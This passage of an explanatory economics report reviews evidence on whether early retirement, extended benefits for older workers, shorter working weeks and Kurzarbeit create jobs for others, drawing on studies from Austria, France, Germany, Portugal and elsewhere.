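These trends fit that argument but don't prove it. If a larger supply of older workers were the only change, their pay should have fallen relative to young workers' pay. It rose, so employers must also have come to value experience more. Bianchi and Paradisi acknowledge this and cite research showing that jobs built around judgement and decision-making grew from 6% of employment in 1960 to more than a third by 2018. The pay gap has also narrowed since peaking at about 55% in the early 2010s, as the oldest members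 of the large post-war generation retired.

### Would earlier retirement do the reverse?

If firms hire or promote fewer younger workers when older ones stay, they might hire or promote more when older ones are paid to leave. Researchers know much more about recent rises in the pension age than about recent early-exit schemes, so predictions about paying older workers to leave depend largely on whether the effects of later retirement also work in reverse.

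For ordinary retirements in stable firms, delaying a retirement has roughly the opposite effect of a worker retiring on time. Ferrari and colleagues found that when a Dutch worker retired on time, the firm made an average of 0.15 extra hires, beginning about three months before the worker left, and 0.13 extra promotions. Some of the older workers had been part-time and some stayed on, so the firm lost an average of only 0.46 of a full-time job. That makes about 0.33 hires and 0.28 promotions for each full-time job lost. A delay of three or four months reduced promotions by almost the same amount, 0.29. It reduced hires by less, 0.13, perhaps because firms made some of them a few months later.

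The German results match even better. The 0.63 hires lost for each older woman who stayed are close to the roughly 0.7 hires that Jäger and colleagues found after a worker's unexpected death, and to Kühlewind's refill rate of 60 to 70% for West Germany's early-retirement scheme of the 1980s. The studies cover different decades and kinds of firm, and the scheme subsidised refilling, so the close match is partly luck. Still, German employers seem to make about two thirds of a hire for each older worker who leaves, and to forgo about as much hiring for each one who stays.

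Suppose the Italian provincial figures also work in reverse. If an additional 1,000 older people left work, about 330 young people and 240 people aged 30 to 54 would find jobs, and total employment would fall by about 430. Young people do better here than in the earlier invented example, where they gained 200 jobs before taxes, but the Italian figures come from a slump and the first few years after a reform.

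Early-exit schemes probably affect the hiring of young workers less than a higher pension age does. A higher pension age affects everyone who reaches it, while an early-exit scheme attracts the people who most want to leave. The British evidence suggests that many of them would have left soon anyway. Employers also influence who goes, and those offering buyouts will be glad to lose the staff whose work they need least. They then have less reason to hire replacements than a firm that loses a worker at a fixed age, especially if software now does part of the work.

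Firms can also stop hiring faster than they can start. An employer who has to keep an unwanted worker can let someone else's temporary contract run out next month, but one who loses a skilled worker must find and train a successor. Badalyan cites an estimate that replacing a highly skilled worker in Germany costs about two months' wages. The losses from late retirement may therefore come sooner and be larger at first than the gains from early retirement.

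In a firm that is cutting staff, a voluntary retirement may save a younger colleague from dismissal. Counting refilled posts would miss this benefit, because the retiree's post disappears. The reverse happened in Italy, where firms that could not let older workers retire laid off other people. But if the firm keeps cutting staff, the younger worker may still be dismissed later.

If Carta and colleagues are right that experienced workers help larger firms expand, making those workers leave early would reduce the number of young people the firms employ. An employer could limit this effect by having older workers train their successors first, as some Dutch firms appear to do when they hire before a retirement.

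The largest difference is the effect on public money. Bertoni and Brunello calculate that in 2015 Italy's reform gained the state €9.6 billion from older people who kept working, through the taxes they paid and the pensions it didn't have to pay them. The reform cost the state €3.8 billion in lost taxes and additional unemployment benefits for younger people. Under an early-exit scheme, the state loses money instead. A comparison of provinces can't detect jobs lost to taxes that the whole country pays, so the estimate of 330 youth jobs leaves out the effect of paying for the pensions.

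## When there are too few vacancies: Austria's benefit extension

When an older person who is already out of work stops looking, no job opens up, but other job seekers may find work sooner. An Austrian programme of 1988 to 1993 provides the strongest evidence that they do.

In 1986 Austria's state-owned steel group began closing plants. To ease the hardship, in June 1988 the government created the Regional Extended Benefit Program, which covered 28 of the country's roughly 100 labour market districts. Unemployed people over 50 in these districts could draw unemployment benefits for 209 weeks instead of 52. To qualify, they needed to have worked for about 15 of the previous 25 years, in any industry. The weekly benefit stayed the same, at about 40% of former gross pay for a median earner. The programme closed to new claimants in August 1993, and the last extended benefits ran out four years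 later.

Claimants still had to look for work, but many looked less or gave up. Eligible men in their early fifties spent an average of 89 weeks on benefit during the programme, compared with 21 weeks in other years. Men over 55 and women over 50 could also use the extra years of benefit to support themselves until they moved to a disability pension, so for them the programme was close to an early-exit scheme.

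### The men who did not qualify

*Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs* (Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller, 2015) studied unemployed men aged 46 to 54 who lived in the programme districts but could not claim the extra benefit because they were under 50 or had worked too little. It compared them with similar men in other districts before, during and after the programme. For example, if unemployment had lengthened by ten weeks in the other districts but by only six weeks among these men, the estimated effect of the programme would be to shorten their unemployment by four weeks.

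Lalive and colleagues also needed to know which of these men were competing with the eligible ones. Austrian job centres recorded the details of each vacancy and who filled it, so they tested whether those details predicted if the person hired was eligible for the programme. When they compared eligible men with men aged 35 to 40, the prediction was wrong less than 7.5% of the time, so the two groups were evidently getting different jobs. The error rate rose to more than a quarter when the comparison was with ineligible men over 50, which made these men, who had short work histories, the closest competitors.

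The table shows the estimated effects of the programme. Weeks without a job include time after benefit ran out, but only for men who eventually found work.

| Group | Weeks on benefit | Weeks without a job | Share unemployed over 26 weeks | Share unemployed over 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible men, 50–54 | +43.4 | +29.2 | +23.7 points | +24.0 points |
| All ineligible men, 46–54 | −3.7 | −2.3 | −1.7 points | −1.3 points |
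| Ineligible men under 50 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −1.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Ineligible men over 50 | −8.9 | −6.9 | −4.9 points | −2.4 points |

Ineligible men were still unemployed for longer during the programme (23.2 weeks on average) than in other years (17.5 weeks). The estimate implies that the average would have been about 27 weeks without the programme. On that basis, the men left unemployment about 16% faster because of it.

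### Could something else explain it?

The government chose these districts because they depended on steel, so their labour markets may have been changing for reasons other than the benefit extension. But a steel slump should have made it harder for everyone there to find work, which would make any gain for ineligible men look smaller, not larger. Lalive and colleagues also left out anyone who had ever worked in steel.

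The timing also fits the programme. The gain peaked in 1993, when the number of eligible people out of work was highest, and disappeared as the extended benefits ran out. It was also larger in districts that had rarely hired from outside the programme area, where local men faced little outside competition. Ineligible men in those districts spent 4.2 fewer weeks without a job, compared with 0.7 fewer in districts that hired more from outside.

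To check further for local shocks, the researchers compared ineligible men over 50 with men in their thirties in the same districts. The older men's time on benefit still fell by six to eight weeks relative to the younger men's. The programme also did not noticeably change how many ineligible men became unemployed or how much they had earned before losing their jobs, so an influx of more employable men is unlikely to explain the result.

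If less competition was the cause, some of the gain should have reached neighbouring districts. Because of this possibility, the main comparison left out neighbouring districts that hired many people from the programme area. Lalive and colleagues examined these districts separately and found that men aged 50 to 54 there spent about four fewer weeks on benefit than similar men further away. Their total time without a job was only about one week shorter, a difference that could be due to chance.

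### How one person's withdrawal helps another

Lalive and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of job search. A person's chance of finding work in a given month is

h = e × f(θ), where θ = v ÷ total search effort

Here e is how hard the person looks for work, v is the number of vacancies, and θ is v divided by the total search effort of all job seekers. The function f rises with θ, so the same effort is more likely to lead to a job when fewer people are competing for each vacancy.

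For an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people are looking equally hard for 25 vacancies, and that

hires per month = 0.2 × √(job seekers × vacancies)

Employers then make 0.2 × √2,500 = 10 hires, and each job seeker has a 10% chance of finding work. Now suppose 36 of the 100 stop looking. The effect on the other 64 depends on how employers respond.

| Employers' response | Vacancies | Hires per month | Each remaining seeker's chance |
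|---|---|---|---|
| Post jobs in proportion to job seekers | 16 | 6.4 | 10% |
| Leave vacancies unchanged | 25 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Post enough to keep hires unchanged | 39 | 10 | 15.6% |

In the first row, vacancies and job seekers both fall by 36%, and nobody's chances improve. In the second, each remaining job seeker has a better chance of finding work, but employers make two fewer hires a month. The third row is the only one in which the remaining job seekers get all the jobs that the other 36 would have taken, as the lump-of-labour view implies.

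Employers respond as in the first row if each additional worker is worth as much to them as the last. In the short run, the scale effect of fixed equipment makes them cut vacancies by less, or even post more. Pay can work against this, because people with four years of benefit can hold out for higher wages, which makes hiring less profitable. Lalive and colleagues found no clear sign that eligible men who returned to work earned more. In one test, however, a pay gap opened between men just over and just under 50 and grew until 1991–93, so the gain might have shrunk if the programme had lasted longer. They also cite economist Ioana Marinescu's study of an American job website, in which longer benefits reduced applications but not vacancies.

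The Austrian estimates show roughly how far the country was from a fixed number of jobs. About 90% of workers in their early fifties in the programme districts were eligible. If all of them had been, less competition would have saved each man not 6.9 weeks without work but about 6.9 ÷ 0.9 = 7.7. Eligible men spent 29.2 more weeks without work even though they faced less competition too, so their reduced search must have added 29.2 + 6.9 = 36.1 weeks. The share offset by weaker competition was therefore

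7.7 ÷ 36.1 = 0.21

It would have been 1 if the number of jobs had been fixed, and zero if employers had posted jobs in proportion to job seekers.

Lalive and colleagues regard 0.21 as a minimum for an extension that covers everyone, because Austrian employers could also hire younger workers outside the programme. But the 29.2-week figure includes only men who eventually found another job. Counting those who never worked again would increase the loss and lower the share.

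### What the gain cost

About 53 of every 100 unemployed men in the study's age range in these districts were eligible. Together, those 53 spent about 2,300 more weeks on benefit, while the other 47 spent about 175 fewer. That is roughly 13 extra weeks of benefit for each week saved. This calculation excludes women and people in neighbouring districts, but their gains are unlikely to offset the difference.

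For a man on median pay, 43 more weeks of benefit cost the state about 17 weeks of his former gross wage. The net cost was lower because some of these men would otherwise have drawn means-tested assistance. Some were also presumably glad to stop working, which is a gain for them.

The programme also drew people out of jobs they already had. The rate at which eligible men became unemployed rose by about a third. *Marginal Jobs and Job Surplus* (Jäger, Schoefer and Zweimüller, 2022) followed jobs from the start of the programme to its end and found that 18.5% fewer survived among the workers it covered. The economy lost the output of the vacated jobs unless employers refilled them. Some ineligible men may have found work by filling them, so part of their gain may have come from these openings rather than from weaker competition for existing vacancies.

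Many of the older workers never returned to work. In *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement*, Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller (2015) found that the extension led more people over 50 to leave the labour market and later claim disability benefits. In the 2013 version of the paper, they judged unemployment insurance for older workers too generous and called the programme "a suboptimal policy". Lalive and colleagues conclude that temporary extensions in a downturn cost society less than studies that look only at the recipients suggest. Zweimüller is an author of both papers, and their conclusions are compatible, because a policy can cost less than those studies suggest and still be too generous.

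### The French experiment

If some job seekers benefit when others search less, they should lose out when others search harder. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested this in France in 2007 and 2008, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*. The government was paying private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each graduate weekly, and the agency received its full fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept working for six months.

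Trials of this kind usually compare people who are offered help with people who are not. If the first group takes jobs from the second, the programme looks successful even though it has created no jobs. Crépon and colleagues avoided this by randomising twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of graduates to be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose which graduates in each area would get the offer. This let them compare graduates who got no offer with similar graduates in areas where nobody was offered help.

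After eight months, unemployed graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who had not. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas with no programme. Most of the 2.5-point gap therefore came from worse outcomes for those without an offer, and the remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

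About two fifths of the unemployed graduates who were offered help accepted it. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who did, 36 found stable jobs because of it, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated graduates in the same areas missed out on stable jobs. The estimates are too imprecise for the researchers to take the net loss of 12 literally, but they could not rule out that the programme had no net benefit. By 12 months, even the difference between graduates who had been offered help and those who hadn't was gone.

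Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. Among graduates who joined as the 2008 recession was setting in, those without help in high-unemployment areas were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job. Elsewhere there was no clear loss. The Austrian results were similar. Ineligible men over 50 spent 7.5 fewer weeks on benefit where there had been few vacancies per job seeker in 1990, but only 1.3 fewer where there had been more. For total time without a job, the difference between the two kinds of market was smaller and could be due to chance.

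The French evidence is less solid than the experiment's design suggests. The losses appeared among men but not women, and the researchers could not explain why. If competition caused the losses, they should have grown as agencies offered help to more of an area's graduates. The researchers did not find this, though the experiment was probably too small to show it.

### Would first-time entrants gain?

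Lalive and colleagues give no estimate for people under 30, but their results suggest that the gain for ineligible men shrinks quickly as the age gap between them and eligible workers widens. Time on benefit fell by 8.9 weeks for ineligible men over 50 and by 3.3 weeks for those in their late forties. Men under 45 did about as well as men of the same age in other districts.

Men in their thirties seem to have gained little from the programme. The estimated gain for men over 50 was 6.5 weeks compared with men in their thirties, and 6.1 weeks compared with men of their own age in other districts. If the younger men had gained too, the first estimate would have been smaller. The margin of error is several weeks, so they may still have gained a little. An 18-year-old looking for a first job competes even less directly with a 52-year-old than a man in his thirties does. The French graduates who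 lost out were competing with other graduates, not with people their parents' age.

Young Italians did lose work when older people had to stay in their jobs. But an employer who must keep paying a 62-year-old has less money and less need for a recruit of any age. A 62-year-old looking for work mainly competes with others applying for the same jobs. Britain's Job Release Scheme at first mostly paid people who were already unemployed. If British employers behaved like Austrian ones, it mainly helped other unemployed people around 60, rather than the school-leavers ministers hoped to help.

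## Sharing work by shortening the week

The shorter working week that many West German unions preferred to early retirement is a form of work-sharing. It appeals to people worried about youth unemployment because nobody has to leave their job and the state has no extra pensions to pay. If a firm cuts its working week from 40 hours to 35 and still needs the same total hours, it needs 14.3% more people (40 ÷ 35 = 1.143).

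The lump-of-labour assumption in its purest form is that the total hours of work are fixed. In practice, how far total hours fall when the working week is shortened depends largely on what happens to pay.

### Hours, pay and headcount

If workers keep their full weekly pay, each hour costs the employer 14.3% more, so employers want fewer hours. The elasticity of labour demand, ε, is the percentage change in total hours when the hourly cost rises by 1%. Total hours become 1.143^ε times what they were. Because each person now works fewer of them,

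headcount after ÷ headcount before = 1.143 × 1.143^ε = 1.143^(1 + ε)

The table shows the change in headcount for several elasticities, depending on how much weekly pay falls.

| ε | Weekly pay unchanged | Pay falls half as much as hours | Pay falls as much as hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed total hours) | +14.3% | +14.3% | +14.3% |
| −0.5 | +6.9% | +10.4% | +14.3% |
| −1 | 0 | +6.7% | +14.3% |
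| −1.5 | −6.5% | +3.0% | +14.3% |

The last column is too optimistic, because some costs, such as recruitment, training and a desk, come with each worker regardless of hours. If someone earns €800 for a 40-hour week and these costs add €100 a week, an hour of labour costs €22.50. If the week falls to 35 hours and pay to €700, an hour costs €22.86, so labour is slightly more expensive even after a proportional pay cut.

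Employers can also use overtime. If staff already work beyond the standard week, shortening it moves some of their hours from ordinary pay to overtime pay. Each employee then costs more, but at a given hourly wage an extra hour of overtime costs the same as before. The firm may therefore prefer to have fewer people working longer. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) cites a 1988 model by Calmfors and Hoel that includes both fixed costs and overtime. In that model, shorter hours create jobs only in a special case in which output is fixed.

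Rested workers may get more done in an hour, as Chapman argued in 1909. Walker's figures imply about 5% more output per hour after a 10% cut in hours. This helps the employer but not necessarily people looking for work, because the firm needs fewer hours to produce the same amount. With 5% more output per hour, the 1.143 in the formula becomes 1.143 ÷ 1.05 = 1.088. At ε = −0.5 and full pay, the gain in headcount shrinks from 6.9% to 4.3%. At ε = −1.5, the loss in headcount shrinks from 6.5% to 4.1%.

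The formula covers only employers' demand for labor. A shorter week might also attract people who could not manage 40 hours. Batut and colleagues note that where employers have enough power to hold wages down, shorter hours at higher hourly pay could raise employment, at least for a while.

### One hour less in France

In 1982, the French government that offered solidarity contracts to older workers also cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39. The prime minister wanted to give unions and employers until the second half of the year to negotiate, but President François Mitterrand imposed the change from 1 February. Employers had to maintain monthly pay for minimum-wage workers already in their jobs, and more than 90% of all workers kept the same monthly pay.

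*Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2000) compared people who worked exactly 40 hours a week in March 1981 with full-time workers already working 36 to 39. A year later, 6.2% of the first group were out of work, against 3.2% of the second. After adjustment for experience, education and industry, and in some versions for earlier years, the estimated effect was between 2.4 and 4 percentage points.

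The comparison group made up only 3.5% of these workers, and its job losses varied a lot from year to year. The gap between the groups was already 2.3 points in 1980, before the reform, and 1.8 points in the opposite direction in 1981. Crépon and Kramarz therefore ran a second test on people whose employers had not yet switched by April 1982. These people also later lost their jobs more often than those already on 39 hours.

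Even so, when a worker loses a job, the job itself may not disappear, because the firm can hire someone else. One hour less at full pay raises the hourly cost by 2.6%. For that to destroy 2 to 4% of jobs, ε would have to be between about −1.8 and −2.6, which is high. More likely, firms replaced some of the people they let go. They had a reason to, because under the law a new recruit on the minimum wage was paid for only 39 hours and so cost about 100 francs a month less than a colleague with protected pay. Crépon and Kramarz estimate that job losses of about 8% among low-paid workers correspond to a net fall in their employment of roughly 2% a year. The study is good evidence that the shorter week put some people out of work, but weaker evidence of how many jobs disappeared.

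German unions negotiated a shorter week industry by industry from 1985, so the cuts came at different times and in different sizes. Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, used these differences to study the effects from 1984 to 1994. Hourly wages rose enough to make up for the lost hours, as the unions had claimed. There was no sign of the new jobs the unions had hoped for, and employment may have fallen. The unions did not choose industries at random, so the comparison can't rule out that those with larger cuts had other problems.

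### The 35-hour week and its tax cuts

France tried again on a larger scale with a 1998 law that set a 35-hour week, starting in 2000 for firms with at least 20 staff and in 2002 for smaller ones. Going from 39 hours to 35 at the same pay raises the hourly wage by 11.4%. To offset some of that increase, the government cut employers' payroll taxes on low-wage workers.

French official studies credit the 35-hour workweek with 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, well below the million its supporters once hoped for, according to Particle.news' *France Reappraises Jospin's 35-Hour Workweek Legacy*. The budget ministry put the cost at €11 to 13 billion a year from 2006. That works out to between €27,500 and €43,000 a year per job, but this is a rough estimate because the jobs date from the reform's first years and the costs from later ones. *The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment* attributes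 the shortfall in jobs partly to firms cutting hours by less than officials had assumed in their forecasts.

The official figure also includes any jobs that came from the tax cuts rather than the shorter week. The firms that cut hours early were not typical, either. *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* describes a 1996 law that paid large subsidies to firms that cut hours substantially and created jobs in proportion. The 1998 law also rewarded firms that cut hours before the deadline and did some hiring. As with the solidarity contracts, employers whose plans already fitted the terms had the most to gain from signing.

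Researchers have used a local law in Alsace and Moselle to try to separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts. The area has two more public holidays a year than the rest of France, a legacy of German rule. Employers there at first counted the two days towards the reduction in hours, which made it about 10% smaller than elsewhere. Matthieu Chemin and Étienne Wasmer compared the area with other parts of France and found no sign that a larger cut in hours had created more jobs. Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, disputed whether the area could settle the question, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. If the reform added 350,000 jobs, it raised private employment by about 2%. A cut one tenth smaller would then have left the area with about 0.2% fewer jobs, a difference far too small to detect given the ordinary variation between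 regions.

The two-year gap between large and small firms allows a stronger test. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) compared employees on either side of the size limit. It found no change in total employment but more turnover, because firms let go of workers who had become more expensive.

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. In the larger firms, the average week fell by about two hours relative to the smaller ones and total hours fell by 6%, but the number of jobs did not change. If work-sharing had succeeded, total hours would have held steady and the number of jobs would have risen.

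They then estimated the effects of the shorter week and the tax cuts separately. This was possible because firms with many full-time staff had to cut hours most, firms with many low-paid staff gained most from the tax cuts, and these were not always the same firms. On its own, the shorter week would have reduced jobs by 4% and total hours by 9.5%. The tax cuts prevented the job losses, at a gross cost of 63% of a year's gross wage for each job saved. The cost is high partly because the state also subsidised jobs that were never at risk.

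The 4% estimate assumes that the effects grow in proportion to a firm's exposure, but a simpler check also found that jobs fell by about 4% in firms that had many full-timers and stood to gain little from the tax cuts. A comparison of local labour markets, which includes firms opening and closing, pointed to losses too. The study can't show whether the losses lasted, because the comparison ends in 2001, just before the small firms had to shorten their week too.

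Total employment did not change, but firms employed more managers and professionals and fewer people in other jobs. *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (Roussille, Carry and colleagues, 2026), another account of the same research, reports that lower-skilled workers lost both employment and earnings, although the tax cuts were meant for the low-paid.

### Fewer hires in Portugal

Portugal's 1996 law gives a cleaner test because employers got no subsidy. It cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 in two steps, in December 1996 and December 1997, and barred employers from lowering monthly pay.

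Studies of individual workers made shortening the week look harmless or even helpful. In *How Working Time Reduction Affects Employment and Wages*, Raposo and van Ours (2008) found that people on more than 42 hours were no more likely to lose their jobs than people already on 35 to 40, and that those on 40 to 42 hours were about 5 percentage points less likely to. A companion paper, *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010), concluded that the law raised employment because firms eliminated fewer jobs. But in the published version of the first study, *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages*, Santos Raposo and van Ours (2010) also found that people who had been working less than 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs. These people were the comparison group, so their increased job losses may explain part of the apparent benefit to the others.

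*Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) looks at whole firms instead, comparing those where at least one employee had to cut hours with those where nobody did. Average hours fell by about 2.5 a week, or 6%, and the hourly wage rose by 6%. Employment fell by about 2%, total hours by 9% and sales by 4%. The paper's figures imply an ε of −1.48, so the Portuguese firms were close to the bottom row of the table above.

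The firms reduced their headcount by hiring less, because Portuguese law made dismissals difficult. Workers whose weeks were shortened could therefore keep their jobs even as firms employed fewer people. Dutch firms also hired less when the pension age rose.

The job loss is not certain. In an earlier paper also called *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, Lopes and Tondini found only a small fall in employment that could be due to chance, and sales that held steady or rose. The later version excludes firms that were probably already cutting hours under union agreements, which makes the comparison more reliable, but a loss of 2% is still small. Both versions found that firms did not hire extra people to make up the hours.

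### Five reforms together

One country's reform can coincide with a boom or a recession, so Batut and colleagues combined all the European cuts in standard hours between 1995 and 2007 for which they had data.

| Country | Change in standard week | Share of employees affected | Rule on monthly pay | Compensation for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, from 1997 | 44 to 40 hours | Over 60% on paper | Unchanged | None |
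| Italy, 1998 | 48 to 40 | 18% | None | None |
| France, 2000 | 39 to 35 | 80% | Unchanged | Lower payroll taxes |
| Belgium, 2002 | 40 to 38 | 33% | Unchanged | Lower payroll taxes |
| Slovenia, 2003 | 42 to 40 | 21% | Unchanged | None |

Within each country, the study compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. In the more exposed industries, hours per worker fell by a further 1.3%. If firms had shared the work fully, employment would have risen by about 1.3%. Instead it fell by 2.6%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 0.7%. That range rules out full work-sharing, but new jobs could still have replaced up to about half the lost hours. Like the comparison of Italian provinces, this method misses effects on the whole country.

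France later did roughly the opposite, setting a minimum work week of 24 hours from 2014. If employers needed a fixed number of hours, total hours would have stayed the same, with fewer people each working longer. *The Effects of the Legal Minimum Working Time* (Carry, 2026) found that total hours in the affected firms fell, and that men working longer hours replaced women working part-time. Employers evidently do not treat two half-time workers as interchangeable with one full-time worker, which makes it hard for any law to convert hours into jobs at a set rate.

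### When pay falls with hours

Pay could explain all the poor results so far, because weekly earnings barely changed in almost every case. But pay did adjust in Quebec, according to Batut and colleagues, when the province gradually cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40. Mikal Skuterud's 2007 study, as Raposo and van Ours summarise it, found that employment there still did not rise, although the hours full-time staff worked beyond 40 fell by 20%.

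This suggests that holding down pay is not enough on its own. But Quebec's cut was small in practice. For someone who had worked 44 hours, a 20% fall in the hours beyond 40 is less than one hour a week. Even perfect work-sharing would have raised employment by only about 2% among those affected, and by less in the whole workforce.

Volkswagen made a much deeper cut. In 1993, after its sales slumped, the company said it had about 30,000 more workers than it needed in a German workforce of roughly 100,000. It agreed with the metalworkers' union to reduce the week from 36 hours to 28.8, spread over four days, and promised not to dismiss anyone for economic reasons for two years. Annual pay fell by less than the 20% cut in hours, and the company spread annual bonuses over the year to protect monthly pay.

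Cutting hours by 20% reduces the amount of work done by as much as dismissing 20 of every 100 workers, but everyone keeps their job. At Volkswagen, the cut was equivalent to about 20,000 jobs. It suited the company because demand for its cars did limit the work in its plants for a time, and its workers had a strong reason to accept lower pay. It saved existing jobs but did not open new ones. It is also unclear how many people Volkswagen would otherwise have dismissed, since it could have shrunk its workforce by leaving posts empty and retiring people early. Governments later subsidised similar temporary cuts in hours across whole economies.

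A national law can't easily copy this deal, because it applies equally to companies with too many workers and companies with too few. *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek* lists eleven national reductions since 1983, from Australia to Mexico, and classifies all of them as keeping pay the same. Mexico's 2026 law cuts the week from 48 hours to 40, which makes an hour of work 20% more expensive if weekly pay is unchanged.

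### Agreements, schedules and long hours

Some Portuguese firms had shortened their week through union agreements before the law forced the others to. Asai and colleagues found no fall in jobs or sales at these firms, although hourly wages rose there as well. Output per hour rose by just as much, so the cost of producing a given amount did not change. Headcount should then stay the same by the formula above, as it did. These firms agreed to the shorter week first, so they were probably the ones that could adopt it most cheaply. Their success is a reason to let firms and unions negotiate, but not evidence that a law would have worked equally well elsewhere.

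Flexible schedules also lower the cost of a shorter week. Portugal let employers average the 40 hours over four months, with up to 50 in a busy week, and France made it easier for firms to vary hours by agreement with their staff. A factory can then schedule longer hours when it has more orders and shorter hours when it has fewer, so it pays for less overtime. But it also has less need to hire extra staff at busy times, so flexibility may prevent job gains from a shorter week as well as job losses.

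Chapman's argument about tiredness should apply most where the week is already long. Asai and colleagues cite research on particular occupations in which output rises in proportion to hours up to a point, then more slowly. Cutting a 48-hour week should therefore reduce output less than cutting a 39-hour week. In Portugal, where many people had been working 44 hours a week, sales per hour rose by 4.4%, which offset most of the 6% rise in hourly wages. Reduced fatigue may not be the only reason. Firms may also have replaced some workers with equipment, since job losses and productivity gains were both larger in industries that rely heavily on machinery.

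France's week was already short, yet after adjusting for the change in the mix of staff, Carry and colleagues found that French firms also produced about 2% more from the same labour and capital. The firms' output fell by only 1% although total hours fell by 6%. The 35-hour week was better at giving employed people more free time without losing much production than at creating jobs.

### Four-day weeks

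Campaigners now argue for shorter hours largely on these grounds. A guide by the European Trade Union Institute (2017) includes employment among its reasons for a shorter week, along with health, stress, gender equality and family life. The evidence is better for these other benefits than for employment. *Working less for more* (Hanbury et al., 2023) reviewed 18 studies of social effects and found well-supported gains in health and well-being and less conflict between work and family. Across 14 studies of economic effects, it found mixed results, with apparently small gains in employment, no clear effect on productivity and some damage to careers. Its findings on jobs are slightly more hopeful than those from tests of national laws.

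Recent trials of a four-day week measure how employees feel and how the business performs. In the largest British trial, in 2022, about 60 companies with some 2,900 employees tried shorter hours at full pay for six months. Staff reported less stress and burnout, revenue held up, and most companies continued afterwards. But the companies had volunteered, presumably because they expected the shorter week to work. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Batut and colleagues cautioned that such trials may not be able to show how a shorter week affects employment.

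A shorter week would probably create few jobs even if every company could repeat the trials' results. A company that goes from 40 hours to 32 without losing output is producing 25% more per hour, so it doesn't need to hire anyone to make up the lost hours.

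## Kurzarbeit: keeping workers on shorter hours through a slump

Volkswagen and its workers had to cover the cost of their shorter week themselves, but under short-time work the state pays part of it. Unlike work-sharing laws, short-time work protects existing jobs and doesn't depend on firms hiring anyone. The firm expects to bring everyone back to full hours, so it keeps trained workers through a few bad months instead of having to replace them.

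The subsidy saves a job if the firm would otherwise have dismissed the worker and still employs that person after the slump. If the firm dismisses the worker once the money stops, the subsidy has only delayed the loss. If the firm would have kept the worker anyway, the money is deadweight. A count of people on short time doesn't distinguish these cases.

### The German rules in 2026

*Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8b)* (2026), a leaflet from Germany's federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), sets out the conditions for Kurzarbeit support. The loss of work must be temporary and result from economic causes or an unavoidable event. A lull that comes every year does not count. In the month concerned, at least a third of the staff must each lose more than 10% of their gross pay. The firm must first have tried to avoid the loss, for example by letting people take holiday or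 use up extra hours they have saved. If the firm has a works council, an elected body that represents its employees, the two must agree on the cut in writing.

Each month the firm decides how far to cut each person's hours. It pays wages for the hours worked and also pays out the short-time allowance, and the agency reimburses it for the allowance. The allowance replaces 60% of lost net pay, or 67% for employees with children. The firm alone pays health, care and pension contributions for the hours not worked, calculated on 80% of the lost gross pay. The agency can place a short-time worker temporarily in another job, and it usually withholds the allowance for three weeks from anyone who refuses a suitable one without good reason.

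Firms can normally use Kurzarbeit for up to 12 months. The government raised the limit to 24 months in December 2024, and the *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) keeps it there until 31 December 2026 at the latest. A firm that has used up its time must wait at least three months before applying again, according to *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025).

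### One worker on half hours

Suppose an employee without children earns €4,000 a month before tax and takes home €2,600. If the firm halves the employee's hours, gross pay falls to €2,000, but take-home pay falls only to €1,550, because tax takes a smaller share of a lower wage. The allowance is 60% of the €1,050 difference, or €630. The take-home figures are illustrative and rounded. The table also assumes that the firm's ordinary contributions are 21% of pay and that contributions for the missing hours are charged at 40%.

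| Per month | Full hours | Half hours on short time |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay for hours worked | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| Short-time allowance | – | €630 |
| Worker's total take-home income | €2,600 | €2,180 |
| Firm's total cost | €4,840 | €3,060 |
| State's taxes and contributions, minus the allowance | €2,240 | €880 |

The worker works half the usual hours and loses 16% of their income. The firm's costs fall by only 37%, because it pays €640 in contributions for the hours not worked. The state is €1,360 worse off.

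If a firm has two such employees and enough work for one, keeping both on half hours costs it €6,120 a month, and dismissing one would cut that to €4,840. The firm pays the difference, €1,280 a month, to keep the second worker. Suppose replacing that worker later would cost two months' wages, the estimate Badalyan cites for highly skilled workers. Keeping the worker is then worthwhile for about six months if the firm is sure the work will return, or about three months if the chance is even.

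The two employees cost the state €2,720 a month between them. If the firm dismissed one of them, the state would pay €1,560 in unemployment benefit at the same 60% rate and lose €2,240 in taxes and contributions, a total of €3,800. Short time is therefore cheaper than a dismissal that leads to unemployment. But if the firm would have kept both employees on full pay, the state spends €2,720 a month without saving a job. On these figures, the state saves money only if the chance of a dismissal is above 72%.

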